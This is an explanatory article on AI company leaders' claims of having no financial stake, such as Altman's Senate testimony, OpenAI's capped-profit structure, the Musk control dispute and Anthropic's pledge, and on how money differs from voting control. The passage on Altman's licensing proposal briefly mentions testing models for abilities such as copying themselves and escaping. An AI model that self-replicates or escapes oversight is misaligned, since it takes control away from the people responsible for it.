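# Claims of personal financial disinterest by AI company leaders

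## What leaders claim about money, and what the claim is meant to show

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had no equity (ownership shares) in the company (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Company leaders make a claim of financial disinterest when they say they have little or nothing to gain financially from the company, or will give the gain away. Several heads of AI companies have made such claims since OpenAI was founded in 2015. Listeners often take them as a sign that the speaker is not seeking power. That interpretation matters more in AI than in most industries because the leaders themselves describe the technology as dangerous. Altman told the same senators that AI creates serious risks and asked for an agency to license the most capable systems.

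Whether a leader's claim about money is accurate is a separate question from whether an accurate claim is evidence of how much he wants power. A leader could own nothing and want power badly, and another could understate his holdings and have no wish to rule anybody.

### Four forms of the claim

"I own no shares" is the plainest form, and Altman is the leader best known for it. Even he has attached a small exception. In June 2023 he said that he had no stake in OpenAI beyond an "immaterial" interest through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run, according to Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*. (An accelerator funds and coaches young companies.)

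The claim "my returns are capped" dates from 2019 to 2025, when OpenAI was a capped-profit company. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and then its chairman, announced that structure with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in a blog post (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times the sum invested, and Brockman and Sutskever expected lower multiples in later rounds. They were describing the rules for everyone with a stake, not Brockman's own holdings. Because OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each holder, outsiders could learn from the post that a cap existed, but not how high it was for any one person.

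Nobody at OpenAI can make that claim now, because in October 2025 the company completed a recapitalisation that exchanged the capped interests for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. OpenAI had described the plan as a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the caps were removed and that Altman took no shares.

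Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says he will give away most of his wealth. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A giving pledge is a public promise to donate a stated share of one's fortune, and it is usually not legally binding. The pledge concerns what the co-founders do with money after they receive it, and anyone who gives away 80% of $5 billion still keeps $1 billion.

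The last form, "I want the votes, not the money", comes from Elon Musk. He told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that he did not intend to spend his proposed pay award and cared about the voting influence that came with it, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). This form is unusual because Musk disclaims an interest in the money while asking for control.

### Money and votes in one small company

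A person can want votes in a company without wanting money from it, or hold a financial stake without votes. Larkspur, an invented company, would sell for $10 million and has 1,000 ordinary shares. Each share entitles its owner to a thousandth of the profits and of the sale price, and to one vote in elections for the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss her. The owner's claim on profits and sale value is called economic rights. Voting control means having enough votes to decide elections and major questions, regardless of how much of the company's value one owns.

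Ana, the founder and chief executive, starts with 600 shares, and Ben starts with 400. These are direct equity, meaning shares or similar units of ownership that people hold in their own names. At this point, each person's share of the money matches their share of the votes, so Ana has 60% of both.

Voting rights and economic rights can be separated. Suppose Ben, who cares about profits but not board elections, swaps his 400 shares for 400 non-voting shares with the same economic rights. Larkspur then issues Ana one special share with 601 votes and no economic rights, and Ana donates all 600 of her ordinary shares to a charity.

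| Holder | Receives if Larkspur sells for $10 million | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | 601 (50.04%) |
| Ben | $4 million | 0 |
| The charity | $6 million | 600 (49.96%) |

Ana can now truthfully say that she would make no money from a sale. She can also outvote everyone else at every board election, and the board decides whether she keeps her job. Ben, who has $4 million at stake, has no say in those elections.

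Real companies do this routinely. Dual-class stock lets a company sell shares to the public while a small group keeps most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, provides for shares much like Ana's and Ben's. The founders hold, through a joint company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote and no economic rights. Another class, mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, has economic rights and almost no votes. The controlling vote doesn't have to belong to a founder. According to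 OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the business through special voting rights that only it holds.

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder is someone who has a majority of the voting power or can choose a majority of the board. Someone with at least a third of the votes also counts if they manage the business and the combination gives them equivalent power. The definition doesn't depend on how much of the company's value the person owns, so Ana would qualify even though her economic interest is zero.

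Ana can truthfully say "I gain nothing from a sale," but not "I own no shares," because she holds the special share. The reverse would be true if she gave up that share and the charity sold 200 of its ordinary shares to an investment fund in which she owns a tenth. She would then own no shares in the company, but in a sale the fund would collect $2 million, and her part of that would be $200,000. This is an indirect stake, an interest in a company that she holds through something else.

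She may also have outside holdings, which are investments in other companies, including ones that do business with her own. Say Ana owns half of the firm that rents Larkspur its computers. If Larkspur signs a $3 million contract with that firm, half of the firm's profit on the contract is hers, whether or not she owns shares in Larkspur. A truthful answer to "Do you have shares in Larkspur?" would not reveal this.

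Boards normally leave the decision on such a contract to disinterested directors, meaning board members with no financial stake in it. Delaware's definition is somewhat wider. A disinterested director must not be a party to the deal, have a material interest in it, or have a material relationship with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit that shareholders in general do not share and that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Disinterest in the legal sense therefore applies to one transaction at a time. Ana is not disinterested when Larkspur's board considers the computer contract, but she may be when it picks an auditor. If a majority of the disinterested directors approve the contract in good faith, knowing the material facts, the law shields it from a challenge based on Ana's conflict. Approval by disinterested shareholders, or proof that the terms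 were fair, also protects it. If most of the board has an interest, the decision has to go through a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

Ana's part is to recuse herself from a decision in which she has a personal interest. *Tax-Exempt Health Care Organizations Revised Conflicts of Interest Policy*, which Brauer and Kaiser wrote for the US tax authority, gives the procedure in a model policy for nonprofit hospitals. The interested person discloses the interest and all the material facts, may make a presentation, and then leaves the room while the others discuss the deal and vote. The policy covers interests held "directly or indirectly, through business, investment or family", and it expressly includes a stake in any firm with which the organisation deals, so Ana's half of the computer firm would count. The remaining members decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict,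 which they can do only if they have been told about it.

OpenAI wrote versions of both devices into its 2019 structure. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including on any payout. According to Robison, Altman's best-known claim, that he took no equity in OpenAI, began with these rules. He originally took none because he sat on the nonprofit's board, and a majority of its directors had to stay independent of the company.

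### From no gain to safe hands

The claim has since come to carry a good deal more than that. When people treat it as reassurance about a leader of an AI company, they are relying on an argument with four steps:

1. The leader stands to gain no money from the company. This is a claim of fact. Anyone with access to the share register, the books of the relevant funds and a list of outside holdings could check it.
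2. So the leader has no selfish motive for running the company. This is an assumption about motive, namely that money is the selfish reward that counts.
3. So the leader has no wish for power. This too is an assumption about motive. It treats the wish for power as a kind of selfishness, or as a means to wealth, which should be absent when selfishness is.
4. So it is safe to trust the leader with powerful AI. Here the assumption is that a leader's motives are what make powerful AI safe or dangerous in his or her hands, and that they will stay as they are.

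Listeners often take even the factual part of the claim to be broader than what the leader said. When a leader says "I own no shares", which covers direct equity, they may hear "I stand to gain no money", which also covers indirect stakes and outside holdings.

Leaders seldom state all four steps themselves. When Altman was asked about his pay in the Senate, he added that he did the work because he loved it, but drew no conclusion about trust. He went a little further three weeks later in Abu Dhabi, when he was asked about his lack of equity. He replied "I like being non-conflicted", and said there was a real chance that OpenAI would have to make "a very strange decision someday", according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Is Staying Private So It Can Make ‘Strange’ Decisions* (2023). This is the boardroom argument again, that a person with no stake can decide without being influenced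 by money. Having no stake does not show whether he wanted to be the one deciding. At the same event, he said he did not want to take OpenAI public because he wanted to keep full control over the technology as it grew more powerful.

Later that June, at a conference in San Francisco, Altman rejected the second step. He said he had enough money but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, including impact, an interesting life and access to important conversations. Economists call such rewards private benefits of control, meaning what a person gains from running a company apart from a share of its profits, such as influence, status and favourable deals. Fast Company's *Sam Altman* reports that when he was asked at the same conference whether the world should trust him, he answered "You shouldn't". He pointed instead to two limits on his position, both unrelated to how much money he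 stood to make. He had no super-voting shares (shares that carry many votes each), and the board could fire him.

Others have drawn different conclusions from Altman's lack of equity. Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, gave the *New York Times* two possible reasons why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer. One was that plenty of people do so once they have enough money. The other, as Robison quotes him, was that "he likes power". Graham accepted that Altman would not profit from the work, but left open the possibility of a self-interested motive, which the argument is supposed to rule out.

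Amodei presents his pledge among remedies for inequality, not as evidence of good character. Later in the essay, he writes that those at the forefront of AI's boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", which treats the two as separate gifts. A reader who takes the pledge about wealth as proof of something about power is making an inference that Amodei does not make. Musk's claim leaves no room for that inference, because he is asking for influence.

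## 2015 to 2019: the nonprofit, the fight over control and the profit cap

OpenAI's earliest claim of financial disinterest was about the organisation, not any person in it. In December 2015 the founders introduced it as a nonprofit research company that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2015) wrote that freedom from financial obligations let it focus better on a positive human impact, and that it would try to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever research director and Brockman chief technology officer. Altman, Musk, Brockman and several other donors had committed $1 billion between them.

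The founders did not rule out people making money in other ways. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during Musk's lawsuit show that, three weeks before the launch, the plan involved a salary from the nonprofit and Y Combinator stock. Musk objected that this "muddies the alignment of incentives" and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. Altman later testified that he gave early employees equity interests of his own, worth a multiple of the $3.75 million he donated, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

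In an email asking for donations, Brockman wrote that he was giving $100,000. He admitted in a deposition that he never did and said he did not believe Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Musk, the largest donor, gave about $38 million.

The founding statement also addressed power, saying that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. Nonprofit status does nothing to bring that about. Under Altman's plan of November 2015, he, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The board would have to consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, so the three of them would have chosen the people who joined them in that decision.

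### Why a ban on profits can earn trust

In 1980 the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann published the best-known explanation of why people trust nonprofits. A nonprofit can make a profit, but it may not pay it out to the people who control it. Hansmann argued that this ban is useful where donors or customers can't easily check what they are getting, a problem known as contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief in a foreign country. The donor doesn't see whether the grain arrives, so the owner of a for-profit relief company could deliver half of it and keep the money left over. The people who control a nonprofit may not keep that money, so the donor has less reason to fear being cheated.

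OpenAI was asking for much the same kind of trust. Although outsiders could not tell whether its researchers were putting safety ahead of revenue, they could see that OpenAI had no shareholders to profit from that revenue.

The economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* that a founder may choose to set up a nonprofit because the ban on keeping its profits works as a commitment. The ban weakens her incentive to exploit donors, volunteers, customers and employees once they depend on her, which makes them more willing to deal with her in the first place.

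Suppose a founder could save $100,000 by quietly cutting the quality of her work, but the harm to her reputation would be as bad for her as losing $60,000. If she owns an ordinary company, she keeps the savings and comes out $40,000 ahead. If she runs a nonprofit, she can't pay herself the savings and can only spend them on comforts such as a better office, which are worth perhaps $30,000 to her, so cheating leaves her $30,000 worse off. Customers who understand this will pay the nonprofit more. If they pay enough, she does better by founding one, even though she cares only about herself.

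Glaeser and Shleifer show, as one of their main results, that "completely self-interested entrepreneurs" choose nonprofit status under certain conditions. The choice is therefore weak evidence of good motives, because a selfish founder may make it too. A nonprofit earns trust through the restriction on distributing its profits, and only for as long as that restriction lasts.

The restriction is also narrow. In Hansmann's definition, which Glaeser and Shleifer adopt, a nonprofit may not distribute profits to "persons who exercise control over the firm". Someone still exercises that control, and they may keep everything they get from the job except profit. A lab director who mainly wants to decide how the world uses AI therefore loses little they care about by giving up dividends.

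Some scholars doubt that the ban even makes nonprofits more honest. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It also rejects the usual method of arguing that they are, which compares what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating.

### Musk's terms

By the summer of 2017, the founders had decided that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, would take far more computing power than they had expected. In July, when OpenAI had 55 employees, Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman proposed staying a nonprofit until the end of the year and running a for-profit from 2018. He reported that Musk also thought the nonprofit might no longer be the right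 form. In August, after OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, Musk told the others it was time for the next step.

Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations that followed comes from the two sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of Brockman's private journal to include in their filings. The documents are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but neither side chose them to give a balanced account.

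Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. He sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it, according to Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and OpenAI and later joined its board. He thought his stake should reflect that he had given more money than anyone else. According to OpenAI, he also told the others on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

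The founders discussed control as a separate matter. In texts about Musk's proposal, Brockman and Zilis worked out that Musk would always have at least three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was greater, and that the board would hold all the power. One of them then asked what power a given percentage of shares would bring. If the board decides everything and its seats don't depend on shareholdings, a 55% stake mainly entitles its holder to money.

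Musk set out the board's structure in an email on the night of 12 September. Investors in the first round, with Musk providing most of the money, would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three, who would in practice be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. Four seats are 57% of a board of seven, a third of a board of 12 and a quarter of a board of 16. Musk called 25% influence his minimum comfort level.

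Nine years later, Musk and OpenAI still disagreed about whether he would have given up his majority. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that new shareholders would have diluted his stake, as they did at Tesla, where he began with a majority and now has around 15%. OpenAI replied that it had no assurance of this, and Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract guaranteeing it.

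In the September email, Musk wrote that his control would be temporary, which supports his account, but his terms did not guarantee it, which supports OpenAI's. He proposed that nobody could join or be removed from the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked, and the other three directors could not have voted his appointees out.

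The explanations of why Musk wanted control come partly from his opponents. OpenAI writes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. According to Quartz, Altman told the jury that Musk did not trust other people with consequential decisions and had made it a rule to work only on ventures he ran. None of these reasons is about getting richer. Altman also testified that when the others asked what would happen to the company if Musk died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

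### The email of 20 September

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture. The negotiation ended five days later, when Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed.

They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but his conduct in the talks had persuaded them otherwise. For example, they said, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest protection. They disagreed, because once the company was close to AGI it would matter more than any individual in it. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build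 a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

In the same email they said they would happily give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with him. They would not accept his unchecked control, but they were not holding out for a larger share of the profits, at least in writing.

The passage addressed to Altman was shorter but bears more directly on his later claims. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement during the process because they did not understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what someone is trying to minimise. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

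The email shows that two colleagues who worked closely with Altman were unsure of his motives six years before he told the Senate that he owned no equity. Their doubts were about a title and about politics, and they did not accuse him of wanting money. Their suspicions, written during a tense negotiation, don't prove that he wanted power for its own sake. In the same email, they credit him with standing his ground against Musk on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to let the question drop.

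Brockman and Sutskever were harder on themselves. They wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pushed on control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Their interest in money had made them careless about someone else's power. That is a real argument for wanting decision-makers who have no financial stake, though such people may still have ambitions of their own.

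Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

### Brockman's journal

Musk told the jury in 2026 that the others really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His best evidence is Brockman's journal. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a 2017 entry in which Brockman described the moment as their only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

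Brockman counted two losses, the freedom to make decisions and money, and he minded both. In his deposition he agreed that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive, and said that "it definitely mattered". In the trial covered by Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), he testified that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion.

Brockman's private note about a billion dollars is hard to reconcile with his offer, in the September email, to give up equity. He may have meant the offer when he made it. But he made it to Musk, whom he wanted to keep as a partner, and Musk never accepted it, so Brockman gave up nothing by making it. The note is better evidence of what he hoped for.

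By November Brockman and Sutskever had decided they wanted a public benefit corporation, often called a b-corp. "Conclusion is we truly want the b-corp," Brockman wrote on 6 November. He worried that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions.

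OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts from the 6 November entry. In them, the two men were weighing whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment to the nonprofit, which they never accepted. OpenAI also says that Musk and his staff knew they preferred a for-profit. The extracts rank the options, with a b-corp that had an "appropriate control structure" first and a well-funded nonprofit second. The reply answers much of the charge of deceit, but it does not address the line about $1 billion, which OpenAI's post leaves out.

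In the same notes, Altman appears to be the founder least attached to any particular structure. He said his views were weakly held, that he cared most about getting the best output, and that if Brockman and Sutskever would not be happy in a nonprofit, they should work out the b-corp. At the trial, he said Musk's demand for complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". Separately, he objected to the proposed division of shares because it gave too little credit for the other founders' work, and he wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya".

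All of them knew the nonprofit label was valuable. In a September 2017 call, while planning the for-profit, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" that they not lose the "moral high ground". Brockman used the same phrase in an email to him the following January, calling it OpenAI's biggest tool and saying they must try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. In the same email, he noted that governments often mistrusted companies' advice and that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's trade-off, in which restricting profit brings trust but makes some people harder to hire.

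Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A year later, OpenAI sent him an advance copy of its plan for a new structure. According to OpenAI, his only comment was to ask that it state explicitly that he had "no financial interest" in the for-profit arm. The published version said he was "not formally involved". OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and he declined.

### How the profit cap worked

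In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new structure, a limited partnership meant to raise money from investors while keeping the nonprofit's restriction in a looser form. In a limited partnership, a general partner is in charge, and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the proceeds. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners, so control was separate from economic rights from the start.

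The first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who also sat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested after the first round, according to Fortune (2019). All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter (its published statement of principles) came before their returns, even if that meant losing their whole stake. OpenAI printed this in a large purple box at the front of the paperwork.

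Under the 100-fold cap, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit owned the rest:

| What the $10 million stake would return without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

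The first two rows would be the same at any other company. An investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth $1 billion would not reach the cap until it was worth at least $100 billion, and would keep every dollar of return up to that point. The cap would limit returns only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that very few companies have. Its leaders expected that it would, and wrote that success would create orders of magnitude more value than they would owe to investors and staff.

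### Did the cap remove the motive to seize AGI's gains?

The argument for the cap was that if AGI produced a large part of the world's wealth, the shareholders of an ordinary company that built it would own that wealth, and would have a very strong reason to build AGI first and keep the wealth. Under the cap, they would get a fixed sum and the rest would go to a charity. Altman later described the structure as a way to "give the AGI to humanity" while still raising capital.

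A cap also changes how investors view risk. Suppose an investor's $10 million stake has already reached the $1 billion cap, and the company could rush out a dangerous system with an even chance of making the stake worth $20 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $10 billion on average, and an investor who cares only about the average will want to take it. With the cap, the average is $500 million, half of what the investor already has, so the same investor will want the company to be careful.

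This is a good argument about investors who are near the cap. It is weaker for those far below it, because a gamble can still multiply their payoff many times over. It also depends on the cap staying where it is. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the AI researcher Irpan (2020) described the doubts people had at the time. Since OpenAI had already restructured once, they asked what would stop it from becoming more like an ordinary company, and how anyone knew that the cap would not rise from 100 times to 1,000 times. OpenAI had written that it might update the arrangement as the world changed. In 2023 the *Economist* reported a rule change under which the cap would rise over time. A 100-fold cap that rises by 20% a year reaches about 619-fold after ten years (100 × 1.2¹⁰). OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025.

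A deeper objection is that the cap limited what investors could earn but not what managers could control. It would not change the gamble for a chief executive who has no shares and wants to lead the company that builds AGI, because that reward isn't money. In the announcement, OpenAI also repeated a promise to merge with another organisation that shared its values if this would avoid a dangerous race, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". It did not mention that its leaders might well lose their positions too.

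OpenAI's founders could reply that the board was there to restrain the managers, and that the rules on financial stakes kept the board honest. One of the doubts Irpan listed was that directors with stakes might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. That was a real danger, and the limits on their numbers and votes gave some protection against it. But the rules considered only financial stakes, so a director who owned none of the company but wanted to run the most powerful company in the world counted as safe.

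### Altman's missing stake

Altman held no equity under this structure. Robison attributes this to a rule that most directors be independent of the company, but that rule alone did not require Altman in particular to go without equity. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were the only employees on it, and all three could have held equity if none of the five outside directors did. But the foundation of one outside director, Hoffman, was an investor. If OpenAI counted that investment as Hoffman's stake, only two of the three employees could hold equity.

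OpenAI's rules also allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on payouts and on other conflicts between investors and the mission. Accepting equity would therefore have reduced Altman's formal power, because he would have lost his vote on some of the most important questions the board could face. None of the released documents shows that he took this into account.

Altman's earliest statement on the subject in the released documents is a text message from October 2022. Musk had sent him a complaint about OpenAI, and Altman showed Zilis a draft of his reply before sending it. He agreed that the situation felt bad, reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him shares, and said he had seen no alternative to the capped structure given how much capital they needed. He also told Musk that he was trying to walk a tricky tightrope as best he could, and wrote, "Fwiw I personally have no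 equity and never have." He did not explain why he had none, or mention the small interest through Y Combinator that he acknowledged publicly in June 2023.

In the same message, Altman, who was a member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI had not described this power in its 2019 announcement.

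## May 2023: Altman tells the Senate he has no equity

On 16 May 2023, seven months after his text to Musk, Altman repeated to a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known sceptic about AI. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced Altman as a former president of Y Combinator, and all three witnesses swore to tell the whole truth. In December 2023, Marcus wrote that Altman had told only half the truth, because he had an interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

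### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities in models, such as copying themselves and escaping.

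Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules. "I love my current job," Altman said. Kennedy asked whether other people would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. (Hendrix's rush transcript prints the offer as Kennedy's own words, evidently by mistake.)

Kennedy then asked Altman about money: "You make a lot of money. Do you?" Altman began, "I make no…", then said, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy called that interesting and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. "I'm doing this cuz I love it," Altman replied. Kennedy ended his questions there, and the next senator, Mazie Hirono, moved on to songs and speeches written by AI.

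The exchange was about pay. Kennedy did not ask whether Altman had an interest through a fund, what else he owned or who could dismiss him. Altman said he did the work because he loved it, but neither he nor Kennedy said that his lack of equity showed he had no wish for power. Kennedy, joking about an agent, treated the lack of equity as bad bargaining.

The earlier question, about running the regulator, had more to do with power. Altman's preference for his current job is weak evidence about his ambition, since the head of OpenAI might well have more influence over AI than the head of an agency that did not yet exist. His licensing proposal is better evidence. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham's suggestion that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. He also told Senator Jon Ossoff that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source researchers,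 which partly answers the suspicion that licences would mainly protect OpenAI from competitors.

Still, asking for a regulator placed no burden on Altman unless Congress created one. He next testified in May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China, and Fortune (2025) reports that he stressed the danger of ill-considered regulation slowing America down. That concern is compatible with wanting a regulator, but his emphasis had changed.

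### The written testimony

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) described OpenAI's capped-profit structure at more length. The nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", and "binding legal commitments" kept the caps in place. Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no board seat. OpenAI's published copy gives the submission date as 22 June, five weeks after the hearing.

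This account does not mention Altman's holdings or give a figure for the cap. It mentions directors' equity only once, to state that independent directors held none. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 counts six of the nine voting directors as independent. Altman was not among them because he was an employee. So the written testimony offered a reason to trust the board, while the answer to Kennedy was about Altman himself.

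A company's structural rules are usually better evidence than a person's account of his finances, because they still apply if his motives change. But OpenAI later dropped these "binding" caps.

### What OpenAI paid him

American nonprofits must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists what they and related organisations pay their directors and senior staff. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gives these figures for Altman:

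| Year | Reported pay | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

All of this came from organisations related to the nonprofit, which itself paid him nothing. His pay was low for the company, where Sutskever received about $322,000 in 2023. "Enough for health insurance" was an understatement, but Altman was right that he did not draw a large salary. The salary can't have mattered much to him. *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024) reports that he was worth at least $2 billion.

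The tax returns cannot confirm Altman's statement that he has no equity because, as Carson and Metz point out, they leave out any pay in the form of equity. Brockman's total for 2023 was $85,184, only about $9,000 more than Altman's, yet Brockman has a stake in OpenAI that he valued in court at almost $30 billion. The return for 2023 also came out in November 2024, a year and a half after the hearing.

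### Admirers, investors and critics

The hearing made Altman famous well beyond the technology industry. Fortune wrote two years later that it had "propelled him onto the global stage". Such influence and status are private benefits of control, and he gained them at the same hearing where he said he had no equity.

Some of the press admired Altman for taking no equity. Analytics India Magazine called the decision inspiring and described him as "a social-minded capitalist". The magazine wrongly reported in the same article that Musk had sold OpenAI shares to Microsoft in 2018. Musk had made donations and never owned shares, so the article's praise was not based on a careful check of who owned shares in OpenAI.

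Investors tend to see a chief executive without shares as a problem, because they normally want founders to gain when the company's value rises. "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest," the venture capitalist Andy Harrison told Fortune (2024). Harrison and the magazine that praised the arrangement both assume that money guides a chief executive's decisions, and neither considers other motives. They disagree about whether money would guide those decisions well.

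Altman himself spoke of other rewards at the Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, where he listed the "selfish benefit" he got from the job and told the audience not to trust him. He complained that having enough money "is not something that is easy to get across to other people". Robison reports that Altman said he had even wondered whether to take a single share "so I never have to answer this question again".

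Owning one share would not have ended the questions, because many people really wanted to know why he did the job. Part of the answer was the access it gave him to political leaders. Bloomberg had to rearrange the conference schedule that day because he was due in Washington in the evening for a White House dinner with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. He was also in the middle of a world tour on which he talked with lawmakers about AI. Altman was open about enjoying this sort of access, which makes his account of his own motives more credible.

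### What was public before the hearing, and what came out later

Altman had already told the *New York Times* in March that he held no stake in OpenAI. His largest known outside holding was in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. According to GeekWire, he had chaired its board since 2015 and personally invested $375 million in it in 2021. That investment did not make his Senate answer false, because Helion is a different company.

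The timing of the Y Combinator disclosure is less clear. Altman acknowledged an "immaterial" interest at the June conference. Robison mentions this exception right after saying that Altman had given the same answer in March, which suggests, but does not quite establish, that he had also told the *Times* about it. If he had, a senator could have found it before the hearing. Either way, Altman did not mention it to Kennedy.

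OpenAI's website also acknowledged the interest by December 2024, when TechCrunch reported on Altman's indirect stakes. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims*, a summary of that report, describes a negligible holding through a Y Combinator fund, which had invested before Altman joined OpenAI full-time. OpenAI later rewrote its structure page to describe the 2025 recapitalisation. The new version lists stakes of 26% for the foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for "current and former employees and investors", and no longer mentions Altman's interest.

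Marcus had made his complaint a year before the TechCrunch report. In the passage Gruber (2026) quotes, he wrote that Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator, which owned a stake in OpenAI, and that Altman must have known this and should have disclosed it. He guessed that the interest, which Altman had called immaterial, "may well be worth tens of millions of dollars".

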